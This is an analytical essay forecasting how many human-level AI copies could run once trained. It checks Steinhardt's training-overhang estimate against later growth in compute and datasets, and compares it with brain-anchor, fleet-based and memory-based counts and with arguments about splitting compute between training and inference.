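| Training compute | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Metaculus alone | 1 million |
| Training compute | 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the 2022 projection alone | 4.5 million |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP, high end of the 2022 projection | 11 million |
| Supply of text | 9.6 trillion tokens, no substitutes | 109,000 |
| Tokens per parameter | 40, as Meta measured for Llama 3.1 405B | 2.9 million |
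| Tokens per parameter | 400, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3 million |
| Compute per token | 2.8 times higher, for synthetic data | 3.5 million |
| Reinforcement learning | Half of training compute | 2.9 million |

Compute and the supply of text can each change the result by a factor of about 20. A tenfold error in compute changes the result only 3.2-fold, while a tenfold error in the number of training tokens changes it tenfold.

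Steinhardt gave no range for tokens per parameter, although raising the ratio from 20 to 400 increases the estimate almost as much as moving compute to the top of its range. He treated departures from Chinchilla scaling mainly as a response to scarce text, and his calculation doesn't include overtraining. At 10²⁸ FLOP, a ratio of 400 would require about 820 trillion training tokens, so developers would probably run short of text before reaching it.

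### How training compute has grown since

The record so far suggests 10²⁸ FLOP is too low for 2030. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 2022 projection for 2025 was 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper end of 1.4 × 10²⁶, so xAI used more than three times the upper end. Grok 4's training compute also roughly matches the projection's low end for 2030, which rules out the slowest compute scenario.

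Reaching 10²⁸ FLOP would take another 20-fold increase, or a factor of only about 1.7 a year from July 2025 to the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2027.

Growth is likely to slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, whose length Epoch AI estimates has increased by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, because a developer who waits can use better chips and algorithms. It expects leading models to reach that length around 2027. Without longer runs, growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times.

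Chip supply may matter more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and its main rivals can therefore grow faster than world supply only for a while, by taking a larger share of it. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Even if the compute used in the largest training run grew only that fast from Grok 4 onwards, it would pass 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2028.

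A single site may already have enough chips for such a run. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 25 percent of its 8-bit speed, it could perform 10²⁸ operations in about five months. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024.

Whether developers want such a large run is less certain. If growth had continued at 5 times a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but no run that large is publicly known. Either developers have kept larger runs private or growth has slowed. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, one reason for a slowdown is that the leading companies have been putting a lot of their compute into experiments to find better training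 methods before committing to long pretraining runs.

Metaculus users also raised their compute forecasts. The highest median later shown on Metaculus, apparently for the end of 2030, is 71.9 million petaflop/s-days, or 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is nearly three times the figure Steinhardt used, but below his average. Using it in his calculation would raise the compute estimate to 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP and increase the overhang by 28 percent. Metaculus closed the question to new forecasts in March 2025, before Grok 4 came out.

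At the other extreme, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Reaching that size would require training compute to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4's level. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run's overhang would be near the top of Steinhardt's range.

### How training datasets have grown since

An overhang of 1.8 million human-years is 473 trillion forward passes. If all the training compute goes to ordinary pretraining, a developer needs about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that overhang.

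Datasets quickly passed the lower bound, an eightfold increase from GPT-3. That is 2.4 trillion tokens measured from GPT-3's actual dataset, or 9.6 trillion measured from the corrected one. In Epoch AI's table of open-weight models, Falcon-180B had passed 2.4 trillion by September 2023, with 3.5 trillion training tokens, and DBRX had passed 9.6 trillion by March 2024, with 12 trillion. Llama 3 followed in April with 15 trillion, about 50 times GPT-3's actual dataset and 12.5 times the corrected one.

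The bound may have been too low because of its starting point. When Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2022, the largest datasets already held about 2 trillion words, or 2.7 trillion tokens. An eightfold increase from there would have put the limit at about 21 trillion tokens, close to the top of their estimate for all high-quality text. Llama 3 would have stayed below that limit, as would Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 18 trillion, but Llama 4 Scout passed it in April 2025 with 40 trillion. Datasets therefore exceeded the hard limit on all three baselines, although the token counts don't show that the later text was as useful as the earlier text.

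Disclosed datasets have reached the lower part of Steinhardt's range. His 400,000 human-years correspond to about 35 trillion tokens, and Qwen3, with 36 trillion, and Llama 4 Scout both have more. The figure to test is his published total, which includes the correction for GPT-3's proportions. Without that correction, his 100-fold increase would bring GPT-3's actual overhang to 340,000 human-years, which is less than the overhang of Kimi K2.5, and the forecast would have come true early.

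Scout's 40 trillion tokens were still the disclosed record in February 2026, and reaching 160 trillion would take a fourfold increase. If no one had set a new record by November 2026, the largest dataset would have to grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year to reach 160 trillion by the end of 2030. At a factor of 2.2 a year, the pace between Chinchilla and Kimi K2.5, it would get there in less than two years.

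A shortage of text probably won't prevent this. The target is about half of the adjusted stock of 300 trillion tokens, and a developer could also reach it with four passes over a dataset the size of Scout's.

Reinforcement learning makes the target overhang of 1.8 million human-years easier to reach. If it uses half the training FLOP in 2030, a developer needs only about 79 trillion pretraining tokens. Cursor's Composer 2.5 may already have reached that share, if Cursor's figure for later training is a share of FLOP rather than chip-hours.

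### The right overhang from a different model

Steinhardt's figures of 10²⁸ training FLOP and 160 trillion tokens imply a model with about 10.6 trillion active parameters, 26 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B and over 300 times as many as Kimi K2.5. Many developers have instead trained sparse models on far more tokens per active parameter.

At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400 tokens per active parameter, the same 160 trillion tokens would correspond to a model with about 395 billion active parameters. Training it would take 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than xAI used for Grok 4. A developer could therefore reach 1.8 million human-years with less than 4% of the compute Steinhardt expected.

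So the overhang could match his forecast even if he is wrong about how it would grow. The later parts of his argument would then need rechecking, because the developer of a smaller model would need far fewer chips, and the model might be less capable.

### What closed models could be hiding

Anyone estimating the overhang of a closed model has to guess both its training compute and its token count. When developers release too little information to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores. Its researchers fit a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute they know, then use the curve to estimate the other model's compute from its score. When they tested the method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, which becomes a factor of about 1.5 in the overhang under the square-root rule. In Epoch AI's wider database, a record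 marked "speculative" may be wrong by a factor of 30.

Not knowing the number of tokens per parameter adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 to 400 tokens per active parameter, that gives 13 trillion to 115 trillion training tokens, or about 150,000 to 1.3 million human-years.

Compute estimates for xAI are better. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on training time, hardware and company statements, and marks the estimate as high-precision. At 20 tokens per parameter, Grok 3 would have had 39 trillion training tokens, about the same as Llama 4 Scout. At 400 tokens per parameter, it would have had 175 trillion and an overhang of 2 million human-years, which is above Steinhardt's forecast. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model. If "more data" means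 more tokens, Grok 4 had more than Scout's 40 trillion.

OpenAI has released a different kind of evidence, its base models' log-perplexity, which is essentially their pretraining loss. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Scores began improving again with GPT-5.3, and they improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The measurements have problems, including a small test set, and changes in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted them.

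The overhang could have grown even if the loss stayed flat, because OpenAI could have reached GPT-4's loss with a smaller, overtrained model, which would have a larger overhang. The recent gains are easier to interpret, because lower loss usually takes more compute, more text or better methods. But the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

We therefore can't tell whether a closed model has already reached 1.8 million human-years. The largest known dataset, from an open model, is within a factor of four of that figure.

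### How much work 1.8 million years is

Rose Hadshar has compared the forecast with human workforces. She assumed that people work 8 hours a day, 5 days a week and 50 weeks a year, which makes 1.8 million human-years about 7.9 million working years. Steinhardt had written that models could do the work in 2.4 months. Matching that pace would take about 40 million people. The world has around 30 million software engineers, and Germany's labour force is about 44 million.

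The comparison depends heavily on the 2.4 months, which Steinhardt got by assuming that each copy works at five times human speed. Faster copies don't finish the whole job sooner, because even if inference is as efficient as training, the chips need as long to do the job as they took to train the model. Elsewhere in the forecast, Steinhardt allowed for a training run of up to 1.2 years.

After a nine-month run, the same chips would match about 10.5 million full-time workers. To match Hadshar's 40 million, the developer would need nearly four times as many chips. If utilisation drops from 25 percent in training to 10 percent in use, the 10.5 million falls to about 4.2 million. That estimate still assumes a model needs no more tokens than a person to do the same job.

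## Other ways to count how many copies could run

Steinhardt divided the compute used in a training run by the compute needed for one token, then divided the resulting number of tokens by a human thinking speed. Other forecasters have used the same training run but replaced the compute per token with an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. A newer group ignores the training run and starts from the developer's fleet, meaning all the AI chips it uses.

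### A training run divided by the cost of a brain

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the brain the usual reference point for this kind of forecast. Nobody had built a human-level AI, so nobody could measure how much compute one would need to run, but the brain at least shows that human-level work is possible with a finite amount. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report also for Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at that rate a human-year of work takes about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP.

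Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, used this reasoning in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He wrote that whoever creates the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP gives 317 million human-years if a copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and 32 million if it needs 10¹⁵. A more cautious version of Karnofsky's figure is 100 million copies for a year. Steinhardt's method gives about 18 million for the same run, because his estimate grows with the square root of training compute and this run uses 100 times as much compute as his run for 2030.

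The largest number comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 report on how quickly AI might take off. He assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, ten times Cotra's median for an AI that would transform the economy, and that running it takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. If developers use a tenth of the world's compute that year for training and another tenth for AIs that do software research, they can run about 3 trillion of these AIs. Davidson argued that with so much compute available, developers would instead reach the same capability earlier, with a smaller training run and far more compute for each copy, so the first AI workforce might be smaller than the human one.

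### A fixed cost per token

Davidson also counted copies of an existing model. In a post on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, he assumed that OpenAI used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 over 115 days, which takes hardware that can perform 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. With half a trillion parameters, GPT-4 would need 10¹² FLOP per token, so the hardware could process 3 million tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second for each copy, it could run 300,000 copies.

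This is training overhang under another name. Davidson's figures imply 10 trillion training tokens and an overhang of 30 trillion, or 114,000 human-years. He counts more than 114,000 copies because his copies finish the work in 115 days instead of a year. For GPT-5 he assumed ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and arrived at 3 million copies, with the increase coming only from the extra data.

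Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the number of copies to grow faster. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he assumed that the cost of a token stays roughly flat as models improve, partly because GPT-4 cost less per token in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. The number of copies then grows in proportion to compute, and he suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. But prices are weak evidence about compute per token, because if chips get cheaper, a flat price means that each token takes more FLOP each year. Aschenbrenner also set human thought at 100 tokens a minute, compared with Davidson's 600, which alone makes Aschenbrenner's count six times larger.

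The next table applies each assumption to the same three training runs, using 500 tokens a minute for human thought.

| Cost of running the model | Run of 10²⁸ FLOP | Run of 10³⁰ FLOP | Run of 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's overhang, kept fixed | 3,400 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| Chinchilla scaling, 20 tokens per parameter | 2.1 million | 21 million | 21 billion |
| Brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 3.2 million | 317 million | 317 trillion |
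| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 317,000 | 32 million | 32 trillion |
| Brain at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | 32,000 | 3.2 million | 3.2 trillion |
| 10¹² FLOP per token, kept fixed | 38 million | 3.8 billion | 3,800 trillion |

*All results are in human-years.*

The brain-based numbers aren't always larger. They assume that running a brain takes the same compute however much goes into training, so 100 times the training compute gives 100 times the work. Under Chinchilla scaling, it gives only 10 times the work, because the model is also ten times larger. A Chinchilla-style model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP has about 9 trillion parameters and needs 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run at the speed of human thought. One trained with Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP would need 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 150 times what he allowed for a human-level system.

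If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the two methods give the same count for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For smaller runs, the brain-based count is lower. So Cotra, Karnofsky and Davidson got larger numbers than Steinhardt mainly because they had much larger training runs in mind. Steinhardt attributes the difference to his allowance for a shortage of text, but that explains less of it.

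Today's models need far less compute to run than a brain is estimated to use. Kimi K2.5, with 32 billion active parameters, needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second to write 500 tokens a minute, roughly 2,000 times less than Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Dividing its training compute by that figure would give fewer than 200 human-years, but its actual overhang is 348,000. Kimi K2.5 isn't human-level, so this doesn't refute the brain-based estimates, but it does suggest that once a model exists, they are a poor substitute for measuring the compute it uses to run.

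A forecaster who assumes that the ratio of training to inference cost never changes, as in the top row, will wrongly conclude that the number of copies stays the same however large the training run becomes. Since the overhang is 3D, a fixed ratio means that the developer never trains on more text.

### Renting more chips than the training run used

All these counts assume that a developer runs its model on the chips that trained it. But a company with a model that could replace skilled workers would have a strong incentive to rent more. It could use the revenue from the rented chips to outbid other customers for more, until its model ran on most of the world's chips. The size of the training run would then determine the number of copies for only a few months.

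One defence of the usual assumption is that rival developers would compete for the same chips, or that a government would keep such a model off outside hardware for security reasons. The security argument is reasonable, though it depends on what governments decide. The competition argument is weaker, because competition limits what each company can run but not the total. If two developers with human-level models bid for the same data centre, its chips will run a human-level model whichever developer wins.

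OpenAI and Anthropic already rent virtually all of the compute capacity they use from cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. From the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres, Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The world total was above 15 million, as The Decoder reported in January 2026. If a developer in OpenAI's position could rent every chip in the world, it could run about nine times as many copies as on the chips it already had. In practice, other companies would need time and a good price to give up their chips, and some would refuse.

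### The AI 2027 forecast

Starting from the stock of AI chips avoids guessing how much computing power a developer would rent for training. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, did this for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, when the leading developer would hold 15 to 20 percent of it.

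In the forecast, only 6 percent of that developer's compute runs AI researchers. Dean argued that a larger share wouldn't help much because it would leave the researchers too few chips for their experiments. He forecast that by the last quarter of 2027, 35 percent of the compute would go to experiments, 22 percent to generating synthetic data, 20 percent to training runs and 13 percent to outside customers.

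Dean converted the 6 percent into a number of copies using memory bandwidth instead of FLOP, because bandwidth limits how fast chips can generate text. He imagined a specialised chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory that can read 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. Another 11 terabytes can hold the stored attention results for 440 copies, each working on a text of 20,000 tokens. The chip must read all 16 terabytes to generate one new token for every copy, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies.

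The developer could instead spread the model over groups of ten chips and run only ten copies on each group. This leaves 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second, which is 30 times faster, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Dean called this a rough calculation that ignored some communication delays, so the speed estimated for the fastest setting is probably too high.

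Dean settled on something between the extremes. In the first quarter of 2027 the developer runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, and by the last quarter 600,000 copies at 430. That is as much output as 8 million and 31 million people thinking without pause. Part of the increase comes from more chips, and part from better methods that shrink the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion. (His summary instead mentions about a million copies at 500 words a second, which would be 2.6 times the output in his table.)

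Calculating from the training run gives a smaller answer for the same scenario. Dean expected a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the 10-trillion-parameter model, which implies an overhang of 10¹⁵ tokens, or 3.8 million human-years. In early 2027, 6 percent of the fleet would process that many tokens in about five and a half months.

Dean's forecasts of chip numbers have been fairly accurate so far. He expected the leading developer to use an average of a million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.1 million that autumn. He expected 18 million in the world by the end of the year, not far above the 15 million Epoch AI counted. His split of compute looks less accurate. He estimated that 40 percent of all compute in 2024 went to training runs and 4 percent to experiments, whereas Denain and Wu found that final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research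 compute spending that year. Some of the difference arises because Dean counted attempts at a next-generation model as training even if they didn't lead to a release.

### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI asked how many "human-equivalent digital workers" OpenAI could run on the tasks its models could already do. The answer, 7 million, took four steps:

- OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44 percent of them, or 480,000, to run models.
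- At realistic speeds, those chips performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.
- GPT-5 probably had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token took 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and the chips could process roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
- ChatGPT sent an estimated 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software to the models, that makes 20 trillion tokens.

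Combining the estimate from chips with the estimate from messages gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The message count was extrapolated from June 2025, when ChatGPT sent 2.6 billion messages a day. The average of 4,000 tokens seems high for a chat reply, unless it includes reasoning that users don't see. The result is still believable, because Google reported that its models processed 980 trillion tokens in a month, or about 32 trillion a day.

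The number of workers depends much more on how many tokens count as a day's work. A person who thinks at Steinhardt's 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would match a day's work by 80 million people. At the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's software tasks, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could match only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million people, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

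The top of this interval is 750 times the bottom, so it gives little support to any particular number. But even the bottom is 40 times the combined staff of the leading AI developers, which Epoch AI puts at about 10,000. That doesn't mean the models could do the staff's work, and Epoch AI said that AI couldn't yet replace 7 million employees.

Epoch AI also applied the brain-based method to the same fleet. Dividing 10²⁵ FLOP per day by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each brain gives about 116,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 60 times larger. The brain-based count should be lower, because GPT-5, like Kimi K2.5, takes far less compute to run than a brain is thought to use.

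### Counting agents from memory chips

A year later, Li and Bye (2026) made a similar count for the whole world in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. Manufacturers of AI chips can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Li and Bye therefore estimated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or equivalents, could be built with the memory that suppliers are expected to ship from 2025 through 2027. They multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as the one behind Claude Code.

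With the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. An agent running all 168 hours of the week works as long as 4.2 employees with 40-hour weeks, so these totals correspond to roughly 33 to 170 million agents running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

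Of the two Epoch AI counts, the 2025 estimate converts tokens into a person's daily work, while Li and Bye compare only hours. An agent may do more than a person in an hour because it works faster, or less because it makes mistakes or waits for a program to finish. At the 2025 estimate's rate of about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, the 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in January 2026 would already have supported some 220 million workers if all the chips ran models. Li and Bye get a similar range from a much larger stock of chips. Long agent sessions take up a lot of memory, which probably explains much of the difference.

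Their estimate also relies on calculated performance, which real systems may not reach. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a check Epoch AI ran on its new index of inference performance. The index estimates how many agents a chip can serve when each has 262,000 tokens already stored and adds about 1,000 new ones per request. In the check, a GB300 running the Kimi K3 model reached only about half the calculated throughput. An error of that size in the agent count would lower 140 million to 70 million, a twofold change, while the range itself is fivefold.

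Customers may not want so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, sales would be between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If developers' revenue continues to grow fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. At today's prices, that would pay for 4 to 8 percent of the compute. The rest would have to be used for research or cheaper services, or sit idle.

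### How developers divide their compute

How well a developer's training run measures the work it could deploy depends on how much of its compute goes to research and how much of that research compute goes to the final run. The table gives the research share for four companies. OpenAI's figures are based on chips, and the others, from a breakdown by Epoch AI, are based on spending.

| Company | Period | Research and training | Inference | Inference share |
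|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Autumn 2025 | 620,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 44% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Zhipu | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The numbers for MiniMax and Zhipu are the most reliable, because both companies had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The numbers for Anthropic come from press reports of its own "optimistic" projections. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's $2.7 billion in inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion.

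According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. These totals don't separate research from inference, so we can't tell from them whether the 2025 shares still hold. A company whose revenue grows faster than its compute would need to use a larger share of that compute to serve customers, unless it served them more efficiently.

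Most research compute goes to experiments and other work besides the final training run. If OpenAI's final runs still took 9.6 percent of research compute in 2025, as Denain and Wu estimate for 2024, they used about 5 percent of the whole fleet's compute. The fleet could then do nearly 19 times as much computing in a year as that year's final runs required. This is the main reason counts from the fleet exceed counts from the training run, and it supports Steinhardt's choice to call his number a lower bound.

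A developer couldn't use all of that difference for new work, because customers already use the inference chips and researchers use the rest. To free up chips, it would have to stop serving some customers or postpone its next model. A company that thought its new model could do better research than its staff might well do this, but it would still need chips for experiments, as Dean assumed.

### The argument for equal spending

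The nearly even split at OpenAI may have a reason. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, argued that developers should use about as much compute for training as for inference, as long as they can replace one with the other. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP to train a model and 100 to run it. If ten times the training lets it serve customers just as well with a tenth of the inference, it can use 10 zettaFLOP for each, and total compute falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20. A developer that starts with 100 for training and 1 for inference would save the same amount if it could make the opposite trade.

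The exchange rate doesn't have to be one to one. Let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that cutting training by a factor of 10^β requires raising inference by a factor of 10^α. A small move along this line leaves the model's performance unchanged, and total compute is at its lowest when a small move in either direction saves nothing:

- Gain and loss balance when α × I = β × T
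- Training's share of the total: α ÷ (α + β)
- Inference's share: β ÷ (α + β)

If α is 2 and β is 1, training should take two thirds of the compute. A developer who splits 300 zettaFLOP evenly could then raise training from 150 to 189 and lower inference from 150 to 95, which would reduce the total by 17 zettaFLOP without making the model worse. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate that cutting training to a tenth requires 25 times the inference corresponds to an α of 1.4 and a training share of 58 percent. For one side to be more than ten times the other, α would have to be above 10 or below 0.1, and no known method of replacing training with inference comes close.

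Erdil thought the argument would most likely fail if developers ran out of ways to save on inference. Customers might then use up most of their compute even with the smallest, most overtrained models that still work. He also left out that memory bandwidth restricts inference more than training, that compute gets cheaper between the training run and the years of use that follow, and that developers don't know in advance how popular a model will be. Zhipu's 5 percent for inference is far from an equal split, probably because the company had few paying customers in early 2025 and was spending in the hope of getting more.

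### When use overtakes training

Erdil was prompted by an early 2024 claim from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, inference compute matches training compute after 30 trillion tokens (3D), which would take 300 days at Altman's rate. (Dean reports that Altman said words, not tokens, which would make it 225 days.) So OpenAI's customers used about as much compute in a year as one large training run.

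By the autumn of 2025 this had changed. OpenAI doesn't disclose D for GPT-5, but 30 trillion tokens is a reasonable assumption given the datasets of open-weight models at the time. The overhang would then be 90 trillion tokens. At Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day, customers would use that many tokens in 4.7 days.

The FLOP estimates give a compatible answer if GPT-5 has 300 billion active parameters, the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Pretraining a model of that size on 30 trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5.4 days of inference at 10²⁵ FLOP per day. With 50 billion active parameters, pretraining would take as much compute as less than a day of inference, because the same chips would process more tokens per day.

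If OpenAI served GPT-5 at that rate for six months, it would use 38 times as much compute on inference as on pretraining. Whether this contradicts Erdil's argument depends on what counts as training. Experiments and failed attempts also improve models and reduce the compute needed to run them, and when they are included, OpenAI's split is close to even. If 38 to 1 were the relevant ratio, OpenAI could save compute by overtraining more, though it may already have overtrained about as much as it can without making the model worse.

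The break-even point could come later than five days for several reasons. The 19 trillion tokens cover all of OpenAI's models, including small ones, so GPT-5 handled only part of them. If reinforcement learning took half of the training compute, the overhang would double and customers would take nine or ten days to reach break-even. A dataset of 60 trillion tokens would have the same effect.

Agents complicate the count further. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026 on a seven-day average, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. But more than 85 percent of the agents' tokens came from stored prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Stored tokens take no new forward pass, so they shouldn't count towards 3D. If 85 percent of the 19 trillion were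 stored, customers would take about a month to match the compute used for training. That correction is too large for OpenAI in 2025, when most of its traffic came from chat and Epoch AI was mainly counting tokens that the models wrote. It could be right for a company that mostly serves agents, though the stored text would still take up memory that could otherwise be used to run more copies.
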